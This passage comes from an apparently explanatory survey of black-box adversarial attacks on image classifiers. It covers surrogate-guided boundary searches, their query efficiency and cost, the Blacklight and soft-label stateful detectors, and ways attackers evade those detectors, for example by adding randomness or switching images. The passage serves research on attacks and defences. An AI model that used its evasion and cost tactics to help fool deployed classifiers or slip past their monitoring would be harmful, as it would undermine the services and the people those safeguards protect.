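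$$v=\frac{g(\theta+\sigma p)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,p+\frac{g(\theta+\sigma r)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,r.$$

The attack then turns the ray in the direction opposite to $v$, which shortens the distance to the boundary. If the surrogate's direction has no effect on the target, the first fraction is close to zero and the attack makes almost no use of that direction. Only these two measurements need a binary search, so each round takes few extra queries. With several surrogates, each has its own term.

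The table shows the average $L_2$ change still needed after a given number of queries in untargeted attacks on ImageNet networks. The column without surrogates gives results for Sign-OPT. A change of 12.3 has a root mean square of about 8 brightness steps.

| Target | Queries | No surrogate | One surrogate | Two surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2,000 | 21.2 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
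| ViT | 2,000 | 25.3 | 22.7 | 11.3 |
| ViT | 10,000 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

The first surrogate, ResNet-50, cut the change needed to fool the similar ResNet-101 by two thirds at 2,000 queries. Against ViT, a transformer, it hardly helped and in the long run did slight harm. Adding ConViT, which is closer to ViT in design, improved the attack on ViT. Similarity between surrogate and target therefore matters much as it does in plain transfer, except that a poor match slows the attack instead of making it fail.

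Ma and colleagues also tested Suya and colleagues' idea using only labels, starting the search from a PGD example made on the surrogate. Against ViT with the ResNet-50 surrogate, this lowered the average change after 1,000 queries from 42.8 to 29.1. The advantage had almost disappeared by 10,000 queries, so a good starting point matters most to an attacker with few queries.

Surrogates helped less in targeted attacks. A direction that leads to the chosen class on the target model may lead to a different class on the surrogate, so the attacker has to aim at some other class there. After 20,000 queries against ViT, Prior-OPT with two surrogates needed an average change of 12.7, while Sign-OPT, which uses no surrogates, needed 8.3. A simpler version of Prior-OPT that takes only the sign of each measurement did slightly better than Sign-OPT, at 7.5.

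### How a service can notice a search

All these searches send the target many near-copies of one image, which ordinary customers rarely do. Blacklight, the detector built by Li and colleagues, looks for such copies:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Read the image as one long row of values, slide a window of 20 or 50 values along it, and turn the contents of each window into a hash, a code that nobody can work backwards from. A secret number mixed into the calculation stops attackers from computing the codes themselves.
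3. Keep the 50 highest codes as the image's fingerprint.
4. Compare the fingerprint with those of earlier queries, whichever account they came from, and flag the image if too many codes match.

A small alteration affects only some of the windows, so near-copies share most of their codes, while unrelated photographs share hardly any. Blacklight detected most of the attacks tested after two to six queries. It needed just under 40 on average to detect the Boundary Attack, which begins far from the original image. An attacker with many accounts could easily get around a ban, so Blacklight rejects each flagged query instead. This reduced the success rate of persistent attackers to zero.

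Some honest customers also send near-copies, such as frames from a fixed security camera, so Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) added a second check in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. Once the detector has found a run of at least 15 similar images, it examines the classifier's scores for them, which the owner has even if customers see only labels. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift, whereas the researchers expected the scores for camera frames to vary without a trend. A standard statistical test for correlation over time distinguishes the two.

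On ImageNet, with camera frames among the honest queries, the new detector's false positive rate was 0.06, compared with 0.42 for Blacklight at its default settings. Tuning Blacklight eliminated its false positives, but it then caught only 54% of attack queries, while the new detector caught nearly all of them. The paper defines the false positive rate as a share of honest queries in one place and of flagged queries in another, so it is hard to tell how many customers would notice the false positives.

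The second check needs 15 images before it can detect an attack. Lee and colleagues detected attacks after about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, which was early enough for the attacks they tested. They did not test DPAttack, which can fool an ordinary ImageNet network on about half of the photographs within 50 queries, and on many of those before the detector has enough images.

Attackers can also adapt to avoid detection. When Liu and colleagues added randomness to DPAttack's queries, Blacklight detected none of the attacks, and 43% succeeded within 100 queries. Lee and colleagues also evaded Blacklight, using a modified Boundary Attack. Their own detector withstood an existing evasion method, but neither paper tests it against DPAttack.

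### When one transferred image is the better choice

An attacker with enough queries to run a search loses almost nothing by first trying a transferred image, which takes one query. If the image succeeds with probability $p$ and a search would take $Q$ queries, trying it first saves queries on average whenever $pQ > 1$. DPAttack averaged 131 queries per success on ResNet-50, so a transfer rate of 1% would be enough. It is harder to decide whether to keep trying transferred images after the first one fails.

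Price now rarely determines whether an attack is practical, since 131 queries cost about 31 cents. A targeted search costs more because most of the money goes to failed attempts. With its limit of 5,000 queries on ImageNet, *GuidedRay* would use about 8,600 queries per success. That would cost $21, which anyone with a serious motive could still afford.

Query limits and detection matter more. With five queries per photograph, DPAttack succeeded 20.5% of the time on ResNet-50. A single image made with DI on a ResNet-50 surrogate succeeded more often against both DenseNet-121 and ViT, though with a slightly larger perturbation budget. For an untargeted attack on an ordinary network, one good transferred image is therefore more likely to succeed than the first few queries of a search.

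A detector like Blacklight makes transfer more attractive, but only for the first attempt on each photograph. A second version made on another surrogate would still be a near-copy of the first, so the detector could flag it. A spammer can avoid this by switching to a different picture after each failure, but someone who needs one particular photograph to get through may have to search with repeated queries and risk detection.

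Transfer can outperform a long search in targeted attacks on everyday photographs. The 2024 attack with up to 64 surrogates succeeded more often on ImageNet networks than *GuidedRay* did, though it used no answers from the target and its perturbation budget was about a sixth as large. The two tests used different networks and classes, and the transfer attack aimed only at "car" and "ship", but these differences probably do not account for such a large gap in budget.

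Search works better than transfer against robust targets, provided that nobody notices the queries. Transfer attacks at 4/255 rarely worked on robust ImageNet networks, whereas DPAttack fooled one such network on nearly half of the photographs within 1,000 queries. If the DPAttack test used the same $\varepsilon = 0.05$ as the main test, its perturbation budget was about three times as large, so the real gap is smaller. Search also suits attackers in fields where nobody has published a good model, since it needs only the target and an input that the target already gets wrong.
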